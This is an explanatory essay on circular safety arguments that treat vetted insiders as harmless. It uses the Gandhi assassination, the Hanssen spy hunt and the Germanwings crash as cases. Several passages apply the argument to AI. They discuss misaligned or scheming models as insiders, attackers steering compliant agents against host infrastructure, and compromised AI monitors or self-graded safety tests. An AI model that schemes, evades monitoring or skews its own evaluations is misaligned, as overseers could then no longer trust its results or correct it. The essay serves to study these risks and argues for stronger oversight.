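# Circular safety arguments that assume safeguarded agents cannot be the attackers

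## What the argument says and why it is circular

Organisations that guard something valuable usually screen, train or monitor the people and machines they allow near it. Sometimes they conclude that, because of these safeguards, no attack can come from inside, so they need to defend only against outsiders. That reasoning is circular if the question was whether the safeguards work. This is an old problem in protecting political leaders, secrets and nuclear material. It now also concerns the developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI), who give AI models access that only staff used to have.

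The killing of Indira Gandhi, Prime Minister of India, was an insider attack. In June 1984 the Indian army entered the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest site, to drive out armed separatists. Death threats against Gandhi and her family followed, and officials put extra security staff at her residence in New Delhi. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) quote H. D. Pillai, the officer in charge of her personal security, as saying that the purpose of the new arrangements "was to prevent an attack from the outside". His team "did not perceive" that an attempt could come from within the house.

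On the morning of 31 October, Gandhi walked from her residence towards her office next door, through a gate where two of her police guards stood. Justice Oza (1988), in *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)*, the Supreme Court of India's judgment on the conspiracy, noted that both men's job was to protect her from intruders and from "any attack from outside". According to the court record, Sub-Inspector Beant Singh had swapped duties with a colleague to be there. Constable Satwant Singh, who was assigned to a different post, had obtained the sentry booth by the gate, which was near a latrine, by claiming to have dysentery. An outsider could not have arranged either change, because both required a place on the duty roster. Beant Singh fired five rounds from his revolver and Satwant Singh fired twenty-five from a carbine, and Gandhi died the same day.

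Other officials had seen the danger and suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of the compound. Gandhi refused, asking how she could "claim to be secular" if one community had to leave her house.

### The terms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. The paper also warns of "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. A circular safety case is a clear example of this.

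A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, by what route, with what abilities, and which of these a defence is meant to stop. Feakins and colleagues suggest that its closest counterpart in safety engineering is the "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike a burst pipe, can choose when to act, as Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her.

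A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an agent from causing harm, such as vetting, training, filtering or monitoring, and a safeguarded agent is a person or AI system subject to one. The protected group is all the safeguarded agents that the person making the argument treats as trustworthy. In Indira Gandhi's case, the protected group was her guards, not Gandhi herself.

An insider is someone or something with authorised access to what is being protected. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that official US definitions mostly say "a person" or "personnel". They argue that AI models on government networks now meet the two conditions that matter, authorised access and the ability to take damaging actions. Malice is not required, since the US task force on insider threats counts harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". *Risk Reporting for Developers'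 Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses "insider" more narrowly, for employees or contractors with privileged access. Either usage is legitimate, but a developer's choice of the narrow one is not evidence that its models are harmless.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its setting, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Every agent in group G is safeguarded.
2. Safeguarded agents do not attack.
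3. So attackers come from outside G.
4. So defences need only face outward.

Records can normally confirm premise 1 by showing that each guard passed the checks, or that each model went through safety training. If premise 2 is also true, step 3 follows, because if no member of G attacks, any attacker must be outside G.

The argument therefore depends entirely on premise 2, which is what the safety case had to prove. Reviewers examine a vetting scheme or a training method to find out whether the agents that come through it will do harm. An author who writes "safeguarded agents do not attack" as a premise has answered that question without investigating it. If a sceptical reviewer asks why the guards are safe, the answer is that they are vetted, and if the reviewer then asks how anyone knows that the vetting works, the answer is that vetted guards are safe.

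Evidence can support a weaker premise, for instance that people who pass a given check attack less often than people who do not. That premise supports only the conclusion that most attackers will be outsiders and that most of the defence should perhaps be directed at them. Whether such a defence is adequate depends on how much damage one insider could do, and it was inadequate for Indira Gandhi, whom two of her own bodyguards killed in 1984.

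The move from step 3 to step 4 has a separate flaw. Even if every attacker is an outsider, an outsider may threaten or trick a member of G into helping, and defences directed only at outsiders will miss that too.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how a safety case can do without premise 2. A misaligned model is an AI model that acts on aims its developers did not intend and would reject, and "scheming" is their word for a model that pursues such aims covertly and strategically. They break the risk into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

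P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | it can) × P(unacceptable outcome | it will scheme)

Assuming premise 2 sets the middle factor to zero. With invented figures of 0.8, 0.01 and 0.5, the product is 0.004, and better controls on the model would lower it further. With zero in place of 0.01, the product is zero however capable the model is and however weak the controls are. No inward-facing control could then ever seem worthwhile, which is step 4.

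Balesni and colleagues judge the science of showing that a model is aligned "too nascent" for a core safety argument, so they do not base their case on the middle factor. Their core arguments, which concern the other two factors, are that the model cannot scheme, that it could do no serious harm if it did, or that control measures would stop it even if it tried to subvert them. Evidence of good alignment may serve only as additional support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) agrees with this approach and calls it conservative to start by assuming that the model is misaligned.

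### Circular arguments and circular definitions

Philosophers have long called this fault begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* repeats an example from Descartes, in which people believe the Bible because it is the word of God and believe in God because the Bible says he exists, so each belief is supported only by the other. The entry also describes a version in which the choice of a word assumes the conclusion. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is "murder" has used a word that already assumes the point in dispute.

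*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, a 2006 conference paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, covers both versions. It sorts 33 fallacies into eight categories for engineers without training in logic. Under "circular reasoning" it lists the circular argument, which uses its claim as one of its own premises, and the circular definition, which defines a key term in a way that makes the claim trivially true.

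A hypothetical laboratory claims in its safety case that nobody with access to its pathogen store will remove a sample. Its evidence is that everyone with access has passed a vetting interview, and its evidence that the interview works is that the people who pass can be trusted with the store. But being trustworthy with the store means not removing samples, so the laboratory is using its claim to prove that same claim.

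A circular definition can make a safety claim impossible to disprove. For example, an AI company might state that no authorised user has ever misused its model, while its terms define an authorised user as an account holder who complies with the usage policy. A customer who uses the model to attack a hospital has broken the policy and therefore doesn't count as an authorised user, so the company's statement remains true. Because no number of such attacks could make it false, a regulator can't use the statement to judge whether customers misuse the model.

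Greenwell and colleagues offer a little evidence that circular reasoning is uncommon in real safety cases. They collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow: one for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, and a preliminary one for managing European airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a combined list. They listed 29, 2 and 14 fallacies respectively, and none was circular reasoning. Most of the 29 were cases of evidence that did not bear on the claim it was supposed to support. Circular reasoning presumably entered their taxonomy from the five general catalogues of fallacies they also used.

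Three cases are a small sample, and these were mostly about accidents and geology, where nobody has to decide whether to trust a guard. The two reviewers also differed a good deal. They agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the aircraft-separation case, partly because one stopped flagging an error that kept recurring. If two careful readers of the same nine pages can differ that much, a charge of circularity should rest on the argument's wording, not on an impression that its authors were complacent.

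The taxonomy also includes "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by the lack of evidence against it. Greenwell and colleagues excuse this only where someone has searched hard for such evidence and found none. An organisation that has accepted step 4 does not search for attacks by trusted insiders, so it will find few, and may then take that as confirmation of premise 2.

### What circularity is not

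Circularity is a different fault from having a false premise. Suppose a security service trusts its staff because a large trial found that its lie detector caught every spy, but the trial was botched. The premise is false, but the service had a reason for it that did not depend on the conclusion, and a better trial could correct the mistake. A circular argument, however, can be faulty even if all its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes begging the question as an epistemic fault, a failure to give grounds for belief, rather than a logical one. If both of Gandhi's guards had been loyal, an argument that presumed their loyalty would have been just as poor, but nobody would have had reason to notice.

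*Is Validity Circular?* (Fulmer, 2024) revisits an old worry that every valid argument is circular, and observes that this kind of circularity, unlike validity, has no settled definition. A rough test is enough for safety cases. If the author can show a reader who doubts the safeguarded agents test results, incident records or attempts by hired attackers to get through, the argument is not circular, though it may still be weak. If the author can only point out that the safeguard exists, the argument is circular.

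An argument can omit a threat because nobody thought to include it. In the whole-airspace study, neither of the proposed arguments covered handovers, when one controller passes an aircraft to another in the next region. Neither argument assumed that handovers were safe, so the remedy is to add the missing part. A circular argument already includes the threat, in premise 2, but lacks the evidence.

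A scope exclusion is a stated decision not to defend against a certain kind of attacker. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, set out the standard threat model for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Their model assumes that no attacker has taken over the computers at either end of a conversation. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* quotes their reason, which is that protection in that situation is "extraordinarily difficult". They state this limit openly and don't claim that the computers are safe. Such an exclusion can still become outdated. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed widening the model because designers often do need to protect users against machines that are compromised, malicious or serving someone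 else's interests.

Balesni and colleagues also leave people who misuse AI systems out of their safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues dropped all "malicious" fallacies from their list because they assumed that people who write safety cases do not set out to deceive. That assumption is an openly stated decision to trust a group of insiders. Nothing is wrong with either choice, but it would be a mistake to cite either document later as proof that the excluded attackers do not exist.

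By these standards, the Gandhi case is mixed. Pillai described a danger that the planners failed to see. Gandhi's refusal was a political judgement, made after officials had raised the danger with her, and it did not depend on any claim that the guards were safe. Nobody is on record as arguing that the guards were harmless because they were guards. The security arrangements were those that step 4 would have produced, but the reasons were different. The proposal Gandhi turned down was also crude, since it sorted guards by religion. A rule requiring a supervisor to approve every change of post would have applied to all the guards, and might have kept the two men apart.

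### Three kinds of inside threat

Disloyal or coerced insiders are the most familiar examples of safeguarded agents who become attackers. Vetting can miss disloyal insiders, and people who were loyal when vetted can become disloyal years later. Bunn and Sagan cite Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a Russian nuclear facility, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A misaligned model would also count as a disloyal insider. Loyal insiders can still be coerced. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, the vault opened only if two managers acted together, so thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing accomplice, and he was acquitted, which suggests how hard it can be to tell coercion from disloyalty even afterwards.

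Attackers can also use well-behaved AI models to carry out their attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers how an attacker might direct AI agents, meaning models that can run code and use internal tools, against the infrastructure that hosts them. The attacker could be an employee, a criminal group, a state or another AI system. Whoever gains influence over such an agent has a capable actor "already positioned inside the target environment". The agent may have no hostile aim and may be following instructions as its developers trained it to. Premise 2 could then be true of the agent's intentions even though the attack came from inside.

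The remaining kind is the compromised overseer. An overseer is a person, team or AI model whose job is to check the conduct of others, as Gandhi's guards were supposed to check everyone who approached her. Bunn and Sagan quote a Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries", and they warn managers not to assume that more guards mean more security. AI developers face the same problem when they use one model to monitor another, or when they use a classifier, a separate AI filter that blocks or flags a model's dangerous inputs or outputs. If a model helps write or grade its own safety test, a clean result is only as reliable as the model, whose trustworthiness the test was supposed to measure.

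## The FBI's search for a spy who worked in the FBI

Robert Hanssen was an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia between 1979 and 2001, with long breaks. The FBI is the lead US agency for detecting espionage, and Hanssen spent most of his career in the part of it that dealt with Soviet spies, so he was a compromised overseer. For years his colleagues looked in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for a spy who turned out to be Hanssen.

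Most of the public record comes from two official reviews. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, is the public summary of a 674-page classified report. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, is often called the Webster report after the commission's chairman. Hanssen betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed, and handed over US strategies for nuclear war. According to the commission, he gave Moscow a total of about 26 computer diskettes and 6,000 pages, and received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

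### How the search settled on the CIA

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important source they had against the Soviet Union. Among them were Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two officers of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, who were working for the FBI. The FBI learned of their arrests in late 1986 and set up a six-person task force to find out whether one of its own employees had betrayed them. Record-keeping was too poor for the task force to list everyone in the FBI who had known about the two men, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, which was an argument from ignorance, since it had not been able to look for one.

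Two more studies followed. One reviewed old allegations of spies in the FBI in chronological order and concluded that there had been two before 1964. The FBI dropped that study in 1989, before it reached the recent losses. The other examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation, but Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations. In the same period, he gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet spies in American agencies.

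A joint FBI and CIA team reported in March 1993 that someone in the CIA had been working for the KGB since 1985. The team listed 40 CIA employees who had known about the lost operations, but it made no comparable list for the FBI. One of the 40, Aldrich Ames, was the spy, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Ames had named Motorin and Martynov to the KGB four months before Hanssen did, so his spying could explain losses that Hanssen had helped to cause.

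By then investigators also had reports of a second spy, supposedly more damaging than Ames. *A Response To The Fourth Man by Robert Baer* (Rita, 2023) describes the search for that spy. Rita joined the CIA's side of the search in 1995 and later wrote the agency's classified history of the unit. He says the unit's task was to find a Russian spy in the CIA, and its candidates were dozens of CIA officers. From late 1996 to late 2000 the team believed the spy was one of them, Brian Kelley.

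Kelley was a spy catcher. In the late 1980s he found the information that led the FBI to investigate Felix Bloch, a State Department official, as a possible Soviet agent. Someone tipped Bloch off, and the case collapsed. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011), Kelley's part in discovering Bloch drew suspicion to him. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, a report first broadcast in 2003, that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the case and that investigators "eliminated everybody but me".

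Eliminating suspects finds the culprit only if the culprit is among them. The FBI was running the investigation of Bloch, so some of its staff also knew about it, including Hanssen, who had given the warning.

### The evidence investigators discounted

The team searched Kelley's house and tapped his phones. He passed an FBI lie-detector test. To trap him, an FBI agent then came to his door posing as a Russian officer and offered him an escape route. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. His lawyer, John Moustakas, told CBS News that the investigators took both results as signs that Kelley was a brilliant spy who could beat the polygraph and see through a ruse.

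If that account is right, the tests were worthless, because no result could have helped Kelley. Suppose investigators think a suspect is 60 per cent likely to be guilty and equally likely to pass or fail a test. If a failure would raise their estimate to 80 per cent, a pass must lower it to 40 per cent, because the two outcomes have to average 60. If they think the test is too unreliable for a pass to lower their estimate much, a failure should not raise it much either.

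Meanwhile several clues pointed towards the FBI, and some towards Hanssen by name:

- In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the concern, though the two men later remembered the conversation differently.
- In 1993 a man approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said that he was an FBI agent. Russia protested, and the FBI opened a case but never identified Hanssen.
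- In 1997 Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying for Moscow, told his questioners that he had heard of Hanssen hacking into an FBI computer. The FBI did not follow this up because it already knew. Hanssen had passed the episode off as a demonstration of weak security.
- In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, urged colleagues to look inside the bureau. Moscow had shown little interest in some of what Pitts could offer, which suggested to Kimmel that it had someone better placed. He says he heard back that the official in charge was "99.9 percent sure" there was no spy in the FBI.

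None of these would have convicted anyone. David Szady, who ran the search, asked CBS News whether a hacked computer or a $75,000 home improvement would by itself mean "we have a spy on our hands", and neither would. But the evidence against Kelley was no better. It included a hand-drawn map of a park where the FBI had seen Russian agents. The park was a tenth of a mile from Kelley's home, but Hanssen lived even closer to it, and the map showed Kelley's jogging routes.

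In August 1999 the investigators confronted Kelley, and the CIA then suspended him for about a year and a half. About eight of the roughly 25 people on the team believed him. According to the Inspector General, several senior FBI managers also had serious doubts. But the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as the spy and did not mention their doubts, so the prosecutors who were supposed to check the FBI's work could not judge how weak the case was.

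The FBI discovered its error through evidence from Moscow. In 2000 it paid $7 million for a KGB file, hoping the file would settle the case against Kelley. The file contained a recording of the spy talking to his Russian handler, and an FBI listener recognised Hanssen's voice. The FBI arrested Hanssen on 18 February 2001, two months before he was due to retire, and later cleared Kelley.

### What Hanssen could see

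From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where his duties took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. His computer was connected to the Automated Case Support system, which held the FBI's case files, and he ran thousands of searches for material he had no reason to see. He also looked up his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to check whether anyone was investigating him.

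The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing, so it did not check employees whom nobody suspected. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone to investigate, because his searches would have been hard to explain innocently.

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found documents about the search for him on the FBI's system. FBI staff had meant to keep such documents off the system but had uploaded many of them by mistake. Within a day he had the name of the CIA suspect and decided to "save" him by warning the KGB's successors. This discovery and his debts were the two reasons he resumed spying that year, after a break of more than seven years. In November 2000 he told his handlers, "Generally speaking you overestimate the FBI's capacity to interdict you", in a letter quoted by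 the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs.

### Circular reasoning or a poor reading of the evidence?

The initial choice of Kelley was based on a poor reading of the evidence, but it was understandable, as the Inspector General also says. Szady says that the leads and the lost cases pointed to the CIA, and that each time his team looked at the FBI, the evidence led it back to the CIA. He calls the charge that the FBI would not investigate its own people a "total exaggeration". He could have shown a sceptic real evidence, including Ames and the Bloch leak. The FBI had also arrested Pitts in 1996, so it clearly knew that FBI agents could spy.

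The rule for opening an inquiry became circular. CIA officers went on the list of suspects because they had known about the lost operations, but the FBI wanted stronger grounds for suspecting its own staff. The Inspector General found it reluctant to suspect itself "in the absence of leads identifying a specific FBI target". Investigators usually identify a specific target by first listing who had access, and nobody had managed to do that for the FBI. The FBI lacked internal suspects partly because it hadn't looked for them, and it treated that lack as a reason not to look. During the whole search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees.

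The investigators inferred step 3 of the argument, that the attacker was outside the protected group, from real but incomplete evidence. They then acted on step 4 and searched only outside that group. If Kimmel is right, one official also came close to stating premise 2, that safeguarded agents do not attack, and gave a number for it.

Even premise 1, that every member of the group is safeguarded, was barely true. In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked him for a detailed account of his finances, and it repeated his background check only once, in 1996. The Inspector General says that the FBI's security programme was "based on trust".

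The same search also used a better way to clear an insider. A senior CIA manager who oversaw the agency's side of the hunt was high on the list of candidates. Rita says that the manager knew the identity of every source helping the investigators, and that a real spy would have betrayed people who threatened to expose him. Important operations he knew about survived, which counted in his favour. The team also considered whether a clever spy might have spared them to protect himself. The inference could have been wrong, but it rested on evidence other than the man's position, and that evidence could have counted against him.

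Investigating colleagues can also harm them. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes an earlier search for a spy inside the bureau that put hundreds of agents' careers under suspicion over three decades. That harm is a good reason to investigate carefully and discreetly, but it is not evidence about where a spy works.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

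Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, may be a second example. He helped investigate the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The Justice Department later named him as the sole culprit. He died before any trial, so no court tested the accusation.

Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, treat Ivins as an insider whose employer missed the warnings. Therapists thought he was highly dangerous, but their records were never reviewed. Nobody acted when subordinates reported bizarre behaviour and said they were afraid of him. Bunn and Sagan suggest that he had been eccentric for so long that colleagues stopped noticing.

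However, a 2011 review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone did not establish where the anthrax came from. The review did not clear Ivins, but it means that the case against him needs other evidence. His behaviour was a reason to review his access to dangerous material whether or not he mailed the anthrax, but it is weak evidence that he did, since Kelley's behaviour had looked suspicious too.

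If the anthrax came from a biodefence laboratory, the scientists best qualified to advise the investigators were also among the few people who could have taken it. This was a problem even if Ivins was innocent. Having a second laboratory repeat an adviser's work reduces the risk that a guilty adviser could mislead the investigation, and it doesn't require accusing anyone.

### The reforms after Hanssen

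The Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003. The one that most directly addressed the circular rule called for a permanent unit whose only job would be to investigate whether someone had penetrated the FBI, even without a named suspect. Others called for a senior official from the CIA or another agency to work in the FBI's counterespionage section, random lie-detector tests, yearly financial disclosure, and audits to catch employees checking whether they were under investigation.

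The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant progress on most of the recommendations. The number of people subject to periodic and random lie-detector tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005, and by 2006 about 10,000 employees had to disclose their finances. The FBI had created the new unit in 2002 but gave it two other programmes to run. For several years it rejected the advice that the unit should do nothing else, and it accepted that advice only shortly before the review appeared. The FBI still had no central store of adverse information about employees.

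By then a real case had already tested the reforms. Leandro Aragoncillo, who had passed classified documents to Philippine contacts while working in the US Vice President's office, applied to the FBI as an analyst. In April 2004 an examiner asked him whether he had ever disclosed classified information to an unauthorised person. He said no, and the lie detector showed no deception. He started work that July and was misusing the case system by September.

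In November a colleague saw Aragoncillo searching for "Philippines" and "corruption", which had nothing to do with his work, and reported it. The security officer noted that she had come forward because people were more cautious since the Hanssen case, but he doubted there was a problem and ordered no audit. He later told the Inspector General that Aragoncillo's background in the Marines and the White House might have influenced him.

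Aragoncillo kept taking documents for another eight months. The FBI examined his searches only after immigration officials asked why he was involved in one of their cases, and it found that he had regularly looked up his own name. It arrested him in September 2005, and he received a ten-year sentence.

His case suggests that the reforms had made staff more willing to report a colleague, but that those receiving the reports could still give a trusted employee the benefit of the doubt. The FBI took about ten months to catch him, compared with more than twenty years for Hanssen, but one case cannot show how many others the new measures deterred or missed. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reported that an FBI assistant director, responding to the 2007 findings, said the bureau intended to carry out the remaining measures but did not say when.

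## Germanwings Flight 9525 and the locked cockpit door

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, kept the reinforced door locked and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The door was meant to keep attackers out of the cockpit, but it protected one who was already inside. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

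### Why airlines reinforced cockpit doors

Before September 2001, some airlines gave every crew member a cockpit key so that a flight attendant could get in and help if a pilot fell ill. The hijackings of 11 September led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to warn, in an emergency rule that October, that an attacker could overpower a flight attendant and take the key.

The next month Congress told the FAA to make airlines strengthen their cockpit doors and keep them locked in flight. It also barred crew members who did not work in the cockpit from holding a key. The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) contains the technical standard. Doors had to withstand handgun bullets, grenade shrapnel and blows of 300 joules, 50 percent more than the toughest level in an existing US standard. They were meant to deter intruders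 and delay them until someone could stop them. US airlines had until April 2003 to fit the new doors, and international rules later required similar ones.

The door's designers planned for a pilot who collapsed. On the Germanwings plane, an Airbus A320, a crew member outside the cockpit could type an emergency code into a keypad. A buzzer would then sound in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door would unlock for five seconds. But a pilot inside could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this indefinitely. The switch lets pilots keep out a hijacker who has forced the code out of a flight attendant, but it also lets a pilot keep out a colleague.

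When someone later asked about emergency access for flight attendants, the FAA replied in *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) that the existing requirements were "sufficiently safe as written".

According to BEA, cockpit doors were reinforced on the assumption that the threat came from outside the cockpit. Regulators did not fully consider a threat from inside, either initially or when they later refined the rules. They could have known about this threat from earlier cases. BEA lists 12 cases since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately crashed a plane, may have done so, or had a mental disturbance that affected the flight. Seven of them happened before September 2001. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his plane into the ground, killing 44 people. In 1999, an EgyptAir co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit put his plane into a dive over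 the Atlantic, killing 217 people, though investigators never established why he did it.

Regulators had just seen hijackers kill thousands of people, and they judged terrorism a bigger danger than pilot suicide. That ranking was defensible, but they overlooked how locking the cockpit door against hijackers would affect the danger from a suicidal pilot. Their reasoning was not circular, and BEA does not describe anyone as arguing that pilots were harmless because they had passed their medical checks.

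### The flight

Flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. At 10:30 local time, with the plane at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. About half a minute after the captain left, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value available, and the plane began to descend.

Four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad to ask for entry. The cabin crew's telephone line to the cockpit then rang four times, and the cockpit recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and finally violent blows. French air traffic controllers called eleven times on three frequencies. The co-pilot did not respond to anyone. He was conscious, since he repeatedly changed the target speed during the descent. The plane hit the mountain at 10:41, just over ten minutes after the descent began.

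BEA could not pick out the sound of the door switch on the recording, so it is unclear when or how often the co-pilot used it. The flight data showed that on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times during a normal descent. This may have been a rehearsal. The settings did not affect the plane's path, and French controllers' screens did not display them at the time.

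Sixteen months earlier, a very similar crash had killed 33 people. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner was alone in the cockpit when a series of altitudes was selected that took the plane down into Namibia. The recorder again picked up knocking and calls from people trying to get in.

### What the doctors knew

The co-pilot, who was 27, needed a new medical certificate every year. He got his first in April 2008, and that August he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts. In 2009 the medical centre of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, postponed and then refused his renewal. In late July it accepted psychiatric advice that he had recovered. His new certificate would become invalid if the depression returned, but it did not require regular examinations by a psychiatrist or more frequent check-ups. Every year until July 2014, examiners who knew his history talked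 to him, watched for symptoms and passed him as fit.

His symptoms returned that December. On 10 March 2015 a private doctor referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis, and two days later signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash. Germanwings never received the sick note. A psychiatrist had also prescribed antidepressants. BEA thinks these doctors probably knew he was a pilot and probably assumed he would not go to work. None of them told the airline or the aviation authorities.

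German doctors who break confidentiality can face up to a year in prison. German law also allows people to act against an "imminent danger", but it gave no clear guidance on whether a pilot with these symptoms posed one. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report such dangers. But pilots who expect their doctors to report them may avoid treatment or conceal their symptoms.

Between annual examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. BEA observes that a mental illness can damage the judgement needed to do this. The co-pilot also risked losing his income if he reported his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would not have replaced his income, though it would have paid a single sum of about €59,000 if he became permanently unfit. The airline's evidence of his fitness was a medical he had passed eight months earlier,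 and it relied on the co-pilot, whose fitness was in doubt, to report any change since then.

Medical standards also relied on the other pilot. Under what aviation doctors call the "1% rule", regulators accept a risk of up to about 1 per cent a year that a given pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. BEA notes that this reasoning fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit, or if the first is trying to crash. The cockpit door let one pilot keep the other out. For mental disorders that might lead a pilot to crash deliberately, BEA suggests a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01 per cent, and says that nobody has shown that closer psychiatric checks could achieve it.

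### The dispute over two people in the cockpit

US airlines already sent another crew member into the cockpit whenever a pilot left it, as Fortune (2015) reported. Lufthansa's chief executive at first said the company did not need such a rule. Lufthansa agreed to adopt one on 27 March, three days after the crash, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015). The same day, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued temporary advice to all European airlines. EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or taking equivalent measures, and asked airlines to assess any new risks.

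The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wanted EASA to drop this advice. ECA (2016) argued that the rule would let people into the cockpit who had sometimes passed weaker background checks than pilots, especially agency staff on temporary contracts. It warned that the door might open more often or for longer, which would help hijackers, and that a flight attendant could distract the pilot and would be unlikely to recognise a technical emergency. ECA also said that appearing to monitor pilots could reduce passengers' confidence in them.

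The concern about confidence is irrelevant to whether a lone pilot is safe. The point about background checks is more serious, because the rule gives more people access to the controls. But ECA treated flight attendants as possible insider threats while relying on stricter vetting to protect against pilots, and the Germanwings co-pilot had passed that vetting. ECA did not claim that pilots were never dangerous, and it supported better medical checks and programmes in which pilots help colleagues in difficulty.

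An EASA task force had already reported in July 2015 that airlines in many countries had long used the two-person procedure, and that neither EASA nor the FAA knew of any incident caused by a flight attendant in the cockpit. The task force recommended keeping the advice and reviewing it after a year.

EASA (2016) received 3,784 responses to its survey for the review, 86 per cent of them from individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the results, it also analysed a smaller group of 268, which included every airline, national authority and trade association that had replied, plus a sample of individuals. In that group, 81 respondents thought the measure effective and appropriate, and 165 did not. The survey measured opinion and could not count suicides that a second person had prevented. EASA also warned that the results might not be representative.

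In July EASA (2016) replaced its advice with a looser version, reprinted in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016). The new text asked each airline to assess the risk of leaving a pilot alone and to decide for itself. The factors to consider included the airline's psychological and security screening, staff turnover and access to psychological support.

An airline would have been reasoning in a circle if it had cited its screening as a reason to let a pilot stay alone in the cockpit but had not checked how often the screening missed serious illness.

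Australia followed EASA two years later. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*, airlines there had concluded that the rule did not reduce risk any further and had little deterrent effect. They worried that the second person might touch switches by accident, and that cabin crew would have less time for their safety duties. They accepted that a second person could help if the lone pilot became ill, but thought the new risks were greater.

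EASA has since returned to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May. The document cites four occurrences between 2012 and 2024, including the Mozambican and Germanwings crashes, and says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and at some European airlines has not revealed new risks that outweigh the danger of a locked-out pilot. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and a national authority can accept a different arrangement if the airline documents that it is equally safe. The second person must be trained, must stay out of the pilots' seats and is responsible for operating the door.

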